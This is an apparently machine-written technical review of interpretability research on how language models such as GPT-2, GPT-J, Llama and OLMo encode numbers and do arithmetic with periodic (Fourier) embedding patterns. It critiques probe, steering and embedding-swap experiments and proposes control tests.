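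The layer-18 MLP's contribution to addition comes mostly from just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the wave with the same period. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd.

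At least in this layer, the Clock and the bag of heuristics can describe the same computation. For questions about hours, one of these neurons responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of steps leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' simple rules. But the outputs of all the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector that points to the correct angle for the sum, so the group as a whole adds angles, as in the Clock.

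Llama's MLPs are also well suited to the multiplication that the Clock requires. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the results. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, one factor depended on the starting point and the other on the number of steps in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But in ordinary sums, both factors of every neuron depended on both numbers, so the neurons aren't clear evidence that the model uses the trigonometric formulas.

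The finding covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how later layers turn 14 into February. The finding also shows that the waves used in addition don't have to come from the number rows of the embedding table. The model never looks up the row for "8" when it answers the question about August, yet by layer 18 it has the same kind of code that it uses to add 6 and 8. That code must come from the row for "August" or from the layers that process it.

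## Reading the answer in the last layers

Waves also appear when the output table turns the model's vectors into scores. Zhou and colleagues applied GPT-2-XL's output table to what attention and the MLPs add in the last 15 layers. The resulting scores for the numbers 0 to 520 had strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The embedding table has the same periods, and GPT-2 also uses it as the output table. The pattern may therefore have entered the scores only at the last multiplication, rather than surviving all 48 layers.

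### What a shared table is evidence of

Researchers have studied numbers in several models with tied tables. GPT-J's tables are separate, according to its released configuration file.

| Model | Tables | What researchers studied in it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | tied | waves in addition |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | tied | number probes across the layers |
| The small models of Fu and colleagues | tied | how training data affects readable digits |
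| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | untied | digit circles, simple rules, the addition module in layer 18 |
| OLMo 2 | untied | number probes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | untied | readable remainders |
| GPT-J | untied | the helix and the Clock |

In a tied model, training adjusts the row for 108 for two uses. The first block uses the row to identify which number the model has read. The model also uses the row to compute the output score for 108, which must be higher than the scores for 107 and 118 when 108 is the right answer.

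To test whether a tied table is shaped more by its use at the input or at the output, Lopardo and colleagues compared the table of a tied OLMo-1B model with the two tables of an untied model with the same architecture. After fitting the best linear map between each pair of tables, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output table and 0.525 with the untied input table. A second comparison, between the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B, gave 0.637 and 0.507, so the tied table was more similar to the output table in both cases.

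Their explanation is that the output side dominates early training. In the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the shared table's gradient (the signal used to update the weights) came from its role in scoring. To test the explanation, they trained another tied model with the input side's gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, its table was slightly more similar to the untied input table (0.222 instead of 0.216) and slightly less similar to the output table (0.369 instead of 0.384). These changes are in the predicted direction but very small, and they come from one training run per setting, so the explanation is less well supported than the comparison of finished tables. That comparison is also limited, because the two OLMo models learned from different versions of the same dataset and because it averages over the whole vocabulary, of which numbers are a tiny part.

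The confound matters most for the readable last digits in the models trained on nine-digit addition. Fu and colleagues trace them to the output, where the scores depend directly on the shared table, so having to answer with remainders after division by 1,000 pushes the table towards periods that divide 1,000. The readable digits may therefore have developed because the model had to produce answers rather than read the operands. Training the same model with separate input and output tables and probing both would show which of these tasks produces the pattern.

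Tying can't be the whole explanation for pre-trained models, because the last digit is also readable from the untied input tables of Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3. It's harder to tell whether tying changes which other remainders are readable. For division by 3, the probe scored 34.3 on the tied Llama-3.2-1B, 73.7 on the tied 3B model and 99.8 on the untied 8B model, which might suggest that tying makes the remainder harder to read. For division by 4, however, the untied model did worst, with scores of 95.7, 98.8 and 82.0 in the same order. The models also differ in size, so these scores can't separate the effect of tying from the effect of size.

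### Why scores can be periodic whatever the model computes

The output table can put waves into the scores even if the vector it multiplies contains no pattern at all. Let $W$ be the part of the output table with the rows for the $N$ numbers, $v$ the vector, and $s = Wv$ the scores. Because multiplying by a matrix and taking a Fourier transform are both linear, we can do them in either order:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} s_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N} = F_k \cdot v,$$

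where $F_k$ is the Fourier transform of the table's rows, as before. Now suppose $v$ is random, with independent coordinates that average 0 and have variance $\sigma^2$. The average power of the scores at frequency $k$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert F_k \cdot v\rvert^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert F_k \rVert^2.$$

On average, the scores from a random vector have the same spectrum as the table, so if the table has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, the scores will too.

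The made-up table of eight numbers and three columns illustrates this. It had its strongest peak at period 2 and a weaker one at period 4. Choose the three coordinates of $v$ by tossing a coin for each, with heads for 1 and tails for −1. Heads, tails, heads gives $v = (1, -1, 1)$, and the scores for 0 to 7 are

$$0,\ -0.75,\ 2.5,\ -0.25,\ 1,\ 0.25,\ 3.5,\ 0.75.$$

Every even number scores higher than the odd number after it, as if the vector encoded "the answer is even". The wave's strength is 7 at period 2, 5.1 at period 4, 2.6 at period 8 and 1.1 at the remaining period. Period 2 is the strongest and period 4 the second strongest for all eight possible results of the coin tosses. The power at each period, averaged over the eight results, exactly matches the table.

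This particularly weakens Zhou and colleagues' comparison with a GPT-2-XL they trained on addition from scratch. They found no spikes in the scores from that model's attention and MLP outputs, and they take this as evidence that the pre-trained model's layers use waves and the other model's layers don't. But the table of the model trained from scratch has no high-frequency spikes either. Since the scores' spectrum tends to follow the table's, the scores may lack spikes only because the table does.

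A spectrum of scores therefore needs a baseline. Researchers can replace the layer's output with random vectors, apply the same output table, and see how strong the spikes are. Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the random ones should vary in the same way. Vectors from passages without numbers would be another good baseline. In an untied model, the relevant spectrum is that of the output table rather than the input table.

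### What the table can't explain

Some of the evidence for waves in the late layers survives this objection. A random vector can make the scores rise and fall every two numbers, but it favours odd numbers as often as even ones. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 of GPT-2-XL favours even numbers, and attention in layer 40 favours numbers with the right remainders on division by 5 and 10. One example could be luck, at least for the even numbers. But when Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave with period 2, the fine-tuned model's answers were correctly odd or even in almost every test problem. The position of the wave's peaks is much better evidence than its strength, but a plot of average strengths doesn't show where the peaks are.

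The output table alone also can't explain the difference between attention and MLPs. In the average spectra, the MLPs have strong slow waves and attention doesn't. Both go through the same output table, so they would have the same spectrum if they wrote random vectors. They must therefore be writing different kinds of vectors into the residual stream.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar evidence in GPT-J's neurons. They selected neurons whose inputs vary with the sum $a + b$ with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100, then applied the output table to each neuron's output. The strongest period in the resulting scores for 0 to 198 was often the same as the period of the neuron's input. The output table alone couldn't produce this match between each neuron's input and output, though it could make a period of 10 common among all the neurons. They were surprised that a period of 200 was also common, and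 suggest that it separates answers below 100 from answers above. But that period is about as long as the whole range they plotted, so any broad rise and fall in the scores could look like this. They also found that 10 was the most common period in GPT-J's final scores, which is weaker evidence because the output table alone might produce it.

The most direct reply is that filtering the waves out of the layers' outputs changes GPT-2-XL's predictions. The damage can't be explained just by how much of the vector a filter removes. The fast waves take up roughly 400 of the vector's 1,600 dimensions and the slow ones about 100, yet for the MLPs it was removing the slow waves that ruined the answers. The filter removes all the fast waves together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the decimal periods. Comparing a narrower filter for periods 2, 5 and 10 with one for an equal number of other fast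 waves would test whether those periods matter in particular.

One can also look for waves directly in the final vectors, without using the output table. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) does this for two small models trained to multiply, one with ordinary training and the other with implicit chain of thought, in which training begins with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. In the implicit chain-of-thought model, the final vectors for the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. In the ordinarily trained model, they had no obvious pattern.

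Two waves are enough to produce this prism. A wave with period 5 places 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 at the five corners of a pentagon, and each odd digit at the same corner as the even digit five away from it, such as 7 with 2. A wave with period 2 then moves the odd digits to the other end of the prism. The paper fits the vectors with six terms, including a constant. Six terms can fit ten points fairly well even without a real pattern, so the prism shape, and its absence in the other model, are more convincing evidence than the fit. The model is small and specialised, but the waves in this plot could not have come from an output table.

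### Reading the answer with a probe

A probe trained on the vectors also avoids the output table. Štefánik and colleagues trained their sinusoidal probes to read the correct answers to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems from the layers of Llama 3.2 3B. Their earlier probes had read numbers already in the prompt.

The probes read the results of addition and subtraction with close to 100% accuracy. They were less reliable on multiplication and division, and much less accurate on problems that the model itself got wrong. The researchers suggest that the model's vectors for products and quotients move away from the wave-like code of the embedding table. They base this on plots of the final vectors in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, using a random pair of numbers for each answer from 0 to 999. Of those answers, 168 are primes, which can only be reached by multiplying by 1, so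 the plots don't test multiplication evenly.

In all four operations, the value the probes read also tends to get closer to the right answer from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues saw the same with the logit lens in GPT-2-XL, where between layers 20 and 30 the top-scoring number was seldom right but often within 10 of the answer. Periodic rows in the output table can't explain this, since those rows are the same for every sum.

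Štefánik and colleagues then checked how often the probes read the correct result from the model's layers when the model answered wrongly. The probes did so for 56.8% of the errors in subtraction, 26.3% in multiplication and 94.4% in division. The researchers conclude that the model often reaches a correct result internally that "does not surface".

These percentages are less informative than they look, partly because the paper doesn't say how many errors they are based on. The model answered 90.38% of multiplication problems correctly, so if both measurements used the same problems, the 26.3% of errors is about 2.5% of all multiplication problems.

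The division figure has a bigger problem. On division problems that the model got *right*, the probes found the correct result 94.1% of the time, which is almost the same as for the errors. So finding the right quotient somewhere in the layers tells us nothing about whether the model will give it. Perhaps the model nearly always works out the quotient and then sometimes loses it. But the test may also be too easy to pass, because it gives the probes a chance at every layer. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 blocks. If each layer's probe had an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one would succeed in

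$$1 - 0.9^{28} \approx 95\%$$

of cases. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their probes aren't independent and the real rate from guessing would be lower. On the other hand, dividing one randomly chosen number by another usually gives a small quotient, and a probe could guess those more than 10% of the time. We could find out by counting how often the layers appear to contain some other number, such as the answer to a different division problem.

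The probes also suggest that particular layers cause errors. In division, layer 5 replaced the previous layer's correct result in over 10% of cases. This is surprisingly early, because in the larger Llama3-8B, attention doesn't copy the operands to the last position until about layer 15, and no layer could calculate a quotient there without them. Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the probes found a negligible number of correct results in the lower layers, so the 10% may describe very few problems.

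Removing layer 5, 9 or 11 alone reduced errors in division by between 27% and 64%. This is better evidence that these layers do harm, because it doesn't depend on the probes being right. The layers could be overwriting a finished answer, but they could equally well be interfering with the operands or with an unfinished calculation.

### Pushing the vector towards the right answer

If the model's errors come from a damaged wave pattern, repairing the pattern should correct them. Štefánik and colleagues tried this by steering, which means adding to a vector during a run to change the output. For one of their probes, they used 200,000 steps of gradient descent to find vectors that the probe would decode as particular numbers. They then moved the model's vector towards the pattern for the right answer. At best, this corrected 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

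The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so this isn't a way to make a model more accurate. The figures also come from the strength of push that worked best for each layer, operation and probe, so a single fixed setting would probably do worse.

A corrected answer also doesn't show that the model was close to getting it right. Near the output, almost any change towards the right answer should help. Adding a positive multiple of the output table's row for 108 to the final vector always raises the score of 108, whatever the model had calculated. Steering towards a randomly chosen wrong number would be a useful comparison. If the model gave that number just as often, the experiment would show that the late layers and the output table respond to the pattern, but it would reveal little about why the original answer was wrong.

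Steering left at least 58% of the division errors uncorrected, even with the right answer supplied and the best setting chosen. If the correct quotient was present in 94.4% of these cases and only needed strengthening, steering should have corrected more of them. Either the probes detect the right answer more often than the model represents it, or the pattern they detect is only part of what determines the model's next token.

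## What happens to predictions when the embeddings differ

Steering changes the vectors near the output, so researchers have to change the embedding table, or compare models whose tables differ, to find out what the table contributes to the answers.

Such experiments can bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that regular number embeddings help a model *learn* arithmetic, that a trained model *uses* the regularity when it calculates, and that a model *requires* the regularity to calculate accurately. For instance, a regular embedding table could greatly speed up learning even if a model with an irregular table would eventually learn to calculate accurately too.

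### Training with a borrowed table

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, to add numbers up to 260. When trained from random weights, the model got 53.95% of the test problems right. They then gave it the embedding table of the pre-trained GPT-2, kept that table fixed during training, and started all the other weights at random again. Accuracy rose to 100%, training took much less time, and the result was the same for five random seeds.

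This is strong evidence that a pre-trained embedding table helps a model learn to add, but weaker evidence that the waves are responsible, because the researchers replaced the whole table at once. The pre-trained table also places numbers of similar size near each other and contains trained vectors for words like "sum" and "total". GPT-2 uses the same table to score its answers, so unless the researchers separated the two uses, the model also received pre-trained output vectors. Freezing the table could also matter, because it takes nearly a third of the model's parameters out of training, which might reduce overfitting to the 27,400 training problems.

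Three more tables would help separate these explanations:

- A frozen table of random vectors would show how much of the gain comes from freezing alone.
- A pre-trained table with the number rows shuffled would show whether it matters which vector belongs to which number.
- A pre-trained table without the waves of periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 would keep the numbers' approximate size. If accuracy dropped back to about 54% with this table, the short waves would be the likely reason for the gain.

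The larger GPT-2-XL did much better without a borrowed table. Trained on addition from scratch, it reached 94.44% accuracy. All its test answers were within 2 of the right one, as we would expect from a model that estimates size well but sometimes gets the last digit wrong. Its table never developed visible short waves, so a large enough model can add small numbers fairly accurately without them. The pre-trained and fine-tuned version reached 99.74%, but the gap of about 5 points can't be attributed to the table alone, because that version started with all of its weights pre-trained.

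Fu and colleagues compared their transformer trained on ordinary text with the version trained on randomly drawn numbers. The two had nearly the same spikes, but only the first had embeddings with readable last digits. They fine-tuned both on addition problems with numbers of up to six and up to nine digits, and the model trained on ordinary text learned much faster in both cases.

The spikes can't explain that difference, since both models had them. The readable digits may not explain it either, because every layer of the second model had also trained on text in which numbers were meaningless, so its attention and MLPs had nothing to learn about them. Swapping only the embedding tables between the two models before fine-tuning would show how much of the head start comes from the embeddings.

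### Building the waves in by hand

Instead of hoping that a model learns a wave-like code, researchers can write one into its input. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, calculate a number's embedding from a formula. They use a pair of coordinates for each digit, a cosine and a sine, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The number 437 is at 252 degrees on the wave with period 10, at 133.2 degrees on the wave with period 100 and at 157.3 degrees on the wave with period 1,000, so its six coordinates are

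$$(-0.31,\ -0.95,\ -0.68,\ 0.73,\ -0.92,\ 0.39).$$

The model adds these to one trainable vector that marks the token as a number. Any number becomes a single token, however many digits it has.

In the ICLR 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues report that a 38-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch with this code did better at addition, subtraction and multiplication than a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. It was the only method they tested that got every test example right, out of more than 100,000. To reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, it needed 1/64 as much data as models that split numbers into digits or into the usual pieces.

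These effects are large, and the periodic structure is certainly present here, but the design changes more than the structure of the input. The model no longer has to assemble a number from several tokens, which took Mistral several layers. The output also differs. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) explains that *FoNE* reads the predicted number from the waves in the final vector, whereas an ordinary model has to score every token in its vocabulary. Testing a model with *FoNE* input and ordinary output would help to separate these advantages.

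A formula also gives a sensible vector to numbers that never occurred in training. This matters much more for the 900,000 six-digit numbers than for the thousand numbers that have their own rows in Llama 3, so the 64-fold saving is a poor estimate of what the waves in an ordinary embedding table contribute.

The designer's choice of structure also matters. xVal, a scheme that Golkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents every number by the same trainable vector multiplied by the number's value. The embeddings therefore lie on a straight line, with no waves, and grow longer as the number grows. *FoNE*'s vectors keep the same average size for all numbers. Each wave in *FoNE*'s code for a sum also depends only on the same wave in the codes for the two numbers being added, so addition can be computed one wave at a time. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number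 embeddings* acknowledges both advantages of *FoNE* but still judges xVal and *FoNE* unsuitable by its own list of requirements.

A structure that makes one operation easier to learn can make another harder. AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, trained small networks without attention to add or multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. Networks that received each number as its value learned addition quickly and solved problems they hadn't seen, but they failed to generalise on multiplication. Networks with a trainable embedding table learned both operations, but only after a long period in which they had memorised the training problems and got new ones wrong.

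The table removes the numbers' order, so the network has to learn a useful arrangement, which takes time. But it can learn one that suits the task. For multiplication, that may be the order of successive powers rather than counting order.

### Whether errors follow the numbers a probe misreads

These experiments concern learning, but Kadlčík and colleagues studied models that had finished training. They looked at whether arithmetic errors involve the numbers whose embeddings their sinusoidal probe misread. Without showing the models any examples first, they gave them additions of two numbers from 1 to 499 and subtractions with positive answers, using numbers from 1 to 999.

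| Model | Addition errors | of which with a misread operand | Subtraction errors | of which with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

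The researchers conclude that the quality of the embeddings is one factor in how well models do arithmetic. But we can't tell whether 41% is a lot without knowing how many of *all* the problems contained a misread number. If the probe misreads a fraction $f$ of the operands, and errors have nothing to do with the embeddings, the expected share is

$$1-(1-f)^2,$$

because a problem counts if either of its two operands is misread. For OLMo 2 13B, a probe that misread 23% of the operands would produce 41% by chance. Kadlčík and colleagues note that the shares tend to be higher for models that the probe reads less well. Chance alone would produce this pattern.

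For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only 4 can be an operand in the additions, and it occurs in 997 of the 249,001 possible problems, or 0.4%. But 4.61% of the addition errors involved a misread operand, more than eleven times the share expected by chance. In the subtractions, at least one of 4, 977 and 999 occurs in 0.6% of the possible problems, but only 0.39% of the subtraction errors involved one of them, which is less than expected by chance.

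In this model, the link between the embedding of 4 and wrong answers is clear for addition and absent for subtraction. If the embedding represented the number poorly, it should cause errors in both. Perhaps additions with a one-digit operand are harder for this model whatever the embedding. Comparing 4 with 3 and 5, which the probe decodes correctly, would test this. If sums with 3 and 5 go wrong just as often, the embedding of 4 isn't the cause.

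The probe may also misread a number that is well represented. Because 0 and 999 are the ends of the range, the probe had to extrapolate beyond the numbers it had trained on whenever the researchers held one of them out. Some of its failures on those two numbers may be due to weaknesses of the probe.

### Repairing four embeddings

An intervention can avoid the problem of base rates. Kadlčík and colleagues kept the trained probe for Llama 3 1B fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 so that the probe would decode them correctly. This moved the four embeddings towards the pattern of the other numbers. They changed nothing else in the model.

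The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions with one of the four numbers as an operand or the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is more direct evidence than the error counts, because the researchers changed the embeddings and the predictions improved. It suggests that the trained model uses at least some of the regularity that the probe detects.

The improvement might not come from the input, though. Llama 3.2 1B, the family's model of this size, uses the same table for input and output, so changing the row for 977 also changes the score of 977 as a possible answer. The reported error rates combine problems in which the four numbers are operands with problems in which they are answers. The researchers could separate the two effects by giving the model a second copy of the table for input and repairing only that copy.

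The size of the effect also allows other explanations. After the repair, the model still got 13.0% of these additions wrong, about five times its error rate on additions in general. The two sets of problems may not cover the same range, but the gap is large. If the probe now reads all four numbers correctly, an embedding can be readable by the probe and still not work well in the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found something similar in GPT-J, where replacing the embedding with a helix worked much less well than replacing the vector after the first block with one.

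Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Moving the four rows the same distance in random directions would show whether any change helps, which seems unlikely. Applying the procedure to numbers that the probe already reads correctly would show whether it improves embeddings in general or only the irregular ones. Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of their experiment anecdotal, because they had only four numbers in one model to repair.

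### Models whose embeddings carry no meaning

If a model needs structure in its input embeddings, a model with arbitrary embeddings should fail. Bochkov (2026) tested this for language in general in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*. He numbered the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary and wrote each number as 16 binary digits. He then repeated those digits 128 times to make a vector of the length the model requires. These vectors stayed fixed throughout training, so they couldn't learn to reflect the tokens' meanings.

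Bochkov trained four versions with about 1.7 billion parameters and a comparison model with an ordinary learned embedding table, each on 100 billion tokens. The scores come from HellaSwag, which tests choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (guessing gives 25%); PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects (guessing gives 50%); and LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

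| Input vectors | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79% | 72.69% | 47.72% |
| Binary codes | 52.40% | 70.51% | 42.75% |
| Scrambled binary codes | 51.44% | 71.16% | 42.29% |
| Binary codes, one extra block | 52.85% | 70.46% | 42.85% |
| Binary codes, rescaled to equal length | 53.34% | 71.49% | 44.52% |

The models with fixed codes learned a lot about language, though the learned table was better on all three tests. The plain codes may not be entirely arbitrary, because related tokens sometimes have neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary. But scrambling the codes made little difference, so the models can't have depended much on neighbouring numbers.

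Adding a block brought the number of trainable parameters to within 2% of the comparison model but didn't close the gap. Rescaling helped more with predicting last words. Before rescaling, a typical code is a vector of length 32, about 35 times its length afterward. The rescaled codes contain no more information about the tokens' meanings than the plain ones, yet they recovered about a third of the learned table's advantage on LAMBADA. This is another reason to be cautious about the GPT-2 transplant, which changed the scale of the vectors as well as their arrangement.

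Each of these models comes from a single training run. In a smaller study with three runs per type, models with the plain codes predicted held-out text slightly better than models with the learned table, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

An earlier study, Bochkov's *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), used frozen vectors based on the visual appearance of characters and also found that the models learned rich linguistic abstractions. It concludes that meaning emerges from the layers and isn't a property of the embedding matrix. The experiments show that layers can supply information about meaning that the matrix lacks, but the conclusion is too strong for ordinary models, whose embedding matrices do contain such information.

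It is easy to see how a single MLP could do this. Suppose a token's code contains $h$ ones. Give a neuron a weight of 1 for each position where the code has a one and −1 for each position where it has a zero. For this token, the weighted sum is $h$. For any other token it is at most $h-1$, because at least one digit differs. A neuron that subtracts $h-1$ and outputs only positive values therefore responds to this token and no other:

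$$\max\bigl(0,\ w \cdot c - (h-1)\bigr) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \text{ is the token's code,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The neuron can then add any vector to the residual stream. A thousand such neurons could replace a thousand arbitrary number codes with a perfect set of waves, and the MLPs in Bochkov's models have 8,192 neurons each. A trained model would probably use fewer neurons to do this. The input embeddings have to distinguish the tokens, but the first block can create the rest of the structure.

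The fixed codes replaced only the input table. All of Bochkov's models kept a separate trainable output table, where word meanings could still develop. An older study of small language models, *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020), found that freezing the output table consistently made predictions poor, even when the frozen vectors came from pre-training. It also found that pre-trained input vectors were considerably better than random ones once the text included rare words. By analogy, a structured table may matter more for a number like 873 than for 10, because the model has fewer chances to learn how to use 873 during training.

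None of Bochkov's benchmarks is specifically about arithmetic. The broadest one includes mathematics questions, but all five models scored close to chance on it, with or without a learned embedding table. His results make it plausible that a model could calculate from meaningless number embeddings, but his benchmarks don't test whether it can.

### OLMo 2 32B, an accurate model with an irregular table

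The best evidence from a pre-trained language model comes from OLMo 2 32B, the clear exception to the wave pattern among the models Kadlčík and colleagues probed. It got 0.05% of the additions wrong, or about 125 of the 249,001 possible problems, while the smaller OLMo 2 13B, which has the waves, got 0.21% wrong.

The 32B model did less well on subtraction, getting 0.37% of answers wrong, more than twice the 13B model's error rate. Its irregular embedding table might be a reason, but so might the wording of the question, since the researchers chose their prompts by testing the 1-billion-parameter models. The 32B model still got more than 99.6% of the answers right, so accurate arithmetic with numbers below 1,000 evidently doesn't require an embedding table with a clear sinusoidal pattern.

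There are at least three ways to explain this, and they have very different implications for the role of the table.

The waves may be present in OLMo 2 32B's embedding table but hidden by noise. Its published spectrum differs from the others in that the usually weak frequencies are noticeably stronger, as they would be if waves were mixed with a lot of irregular variation. The probe had at most 950 numbers from which to learn which of several thousand dimensions to ignore, whereas the model's first block was trained on a vast amount of text and could have learned to pick out the less noisy directions. If so, the model uses waves that the researchers' tools detect poorly.

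The embedding table may instead do little more than distinguish the numbers. The first block would then look up each number and write a regular code for it into the residual stream, as in the example with binary codes. This would be an extreme version of what happens in other models, where the first MLP is important at the operand positions.

Or the model may not use waves at any stage, and may instead represent digits in some other form or rely on many rules about particular numbers. The same may be true of the small transformer from Fu and colleagues that learned to add without readable digits in its embedding table.

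A good first test would be to run the numbers from 0 to 999 through the first block of OLMo 2 32B and train the same sinusoidal probe on the output. If the probe still failed there and in the middle layers, the model would probably be encoding numbers another way. If it succeeded, the sinusoidal pattern could come from either the embedding table or the first block.

To test whether a model depends on waves in its embedding table or needs only distinct inputs, researchers could fit waves to the embedding rows, subtract the fitted part, and test the model's arithmetic again. If the answers stayed correct, the model would not depend on those waves. If they got much worse, researchers could remove an equally large part of the original rows in random directions and compare the results. Accuracy should fall by about the same amount in both tests if the model needs only distinct inputs.

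Štefánik and colleagues have already built most of the tools for this, but they haven't applied them to OLMo 2 32B.
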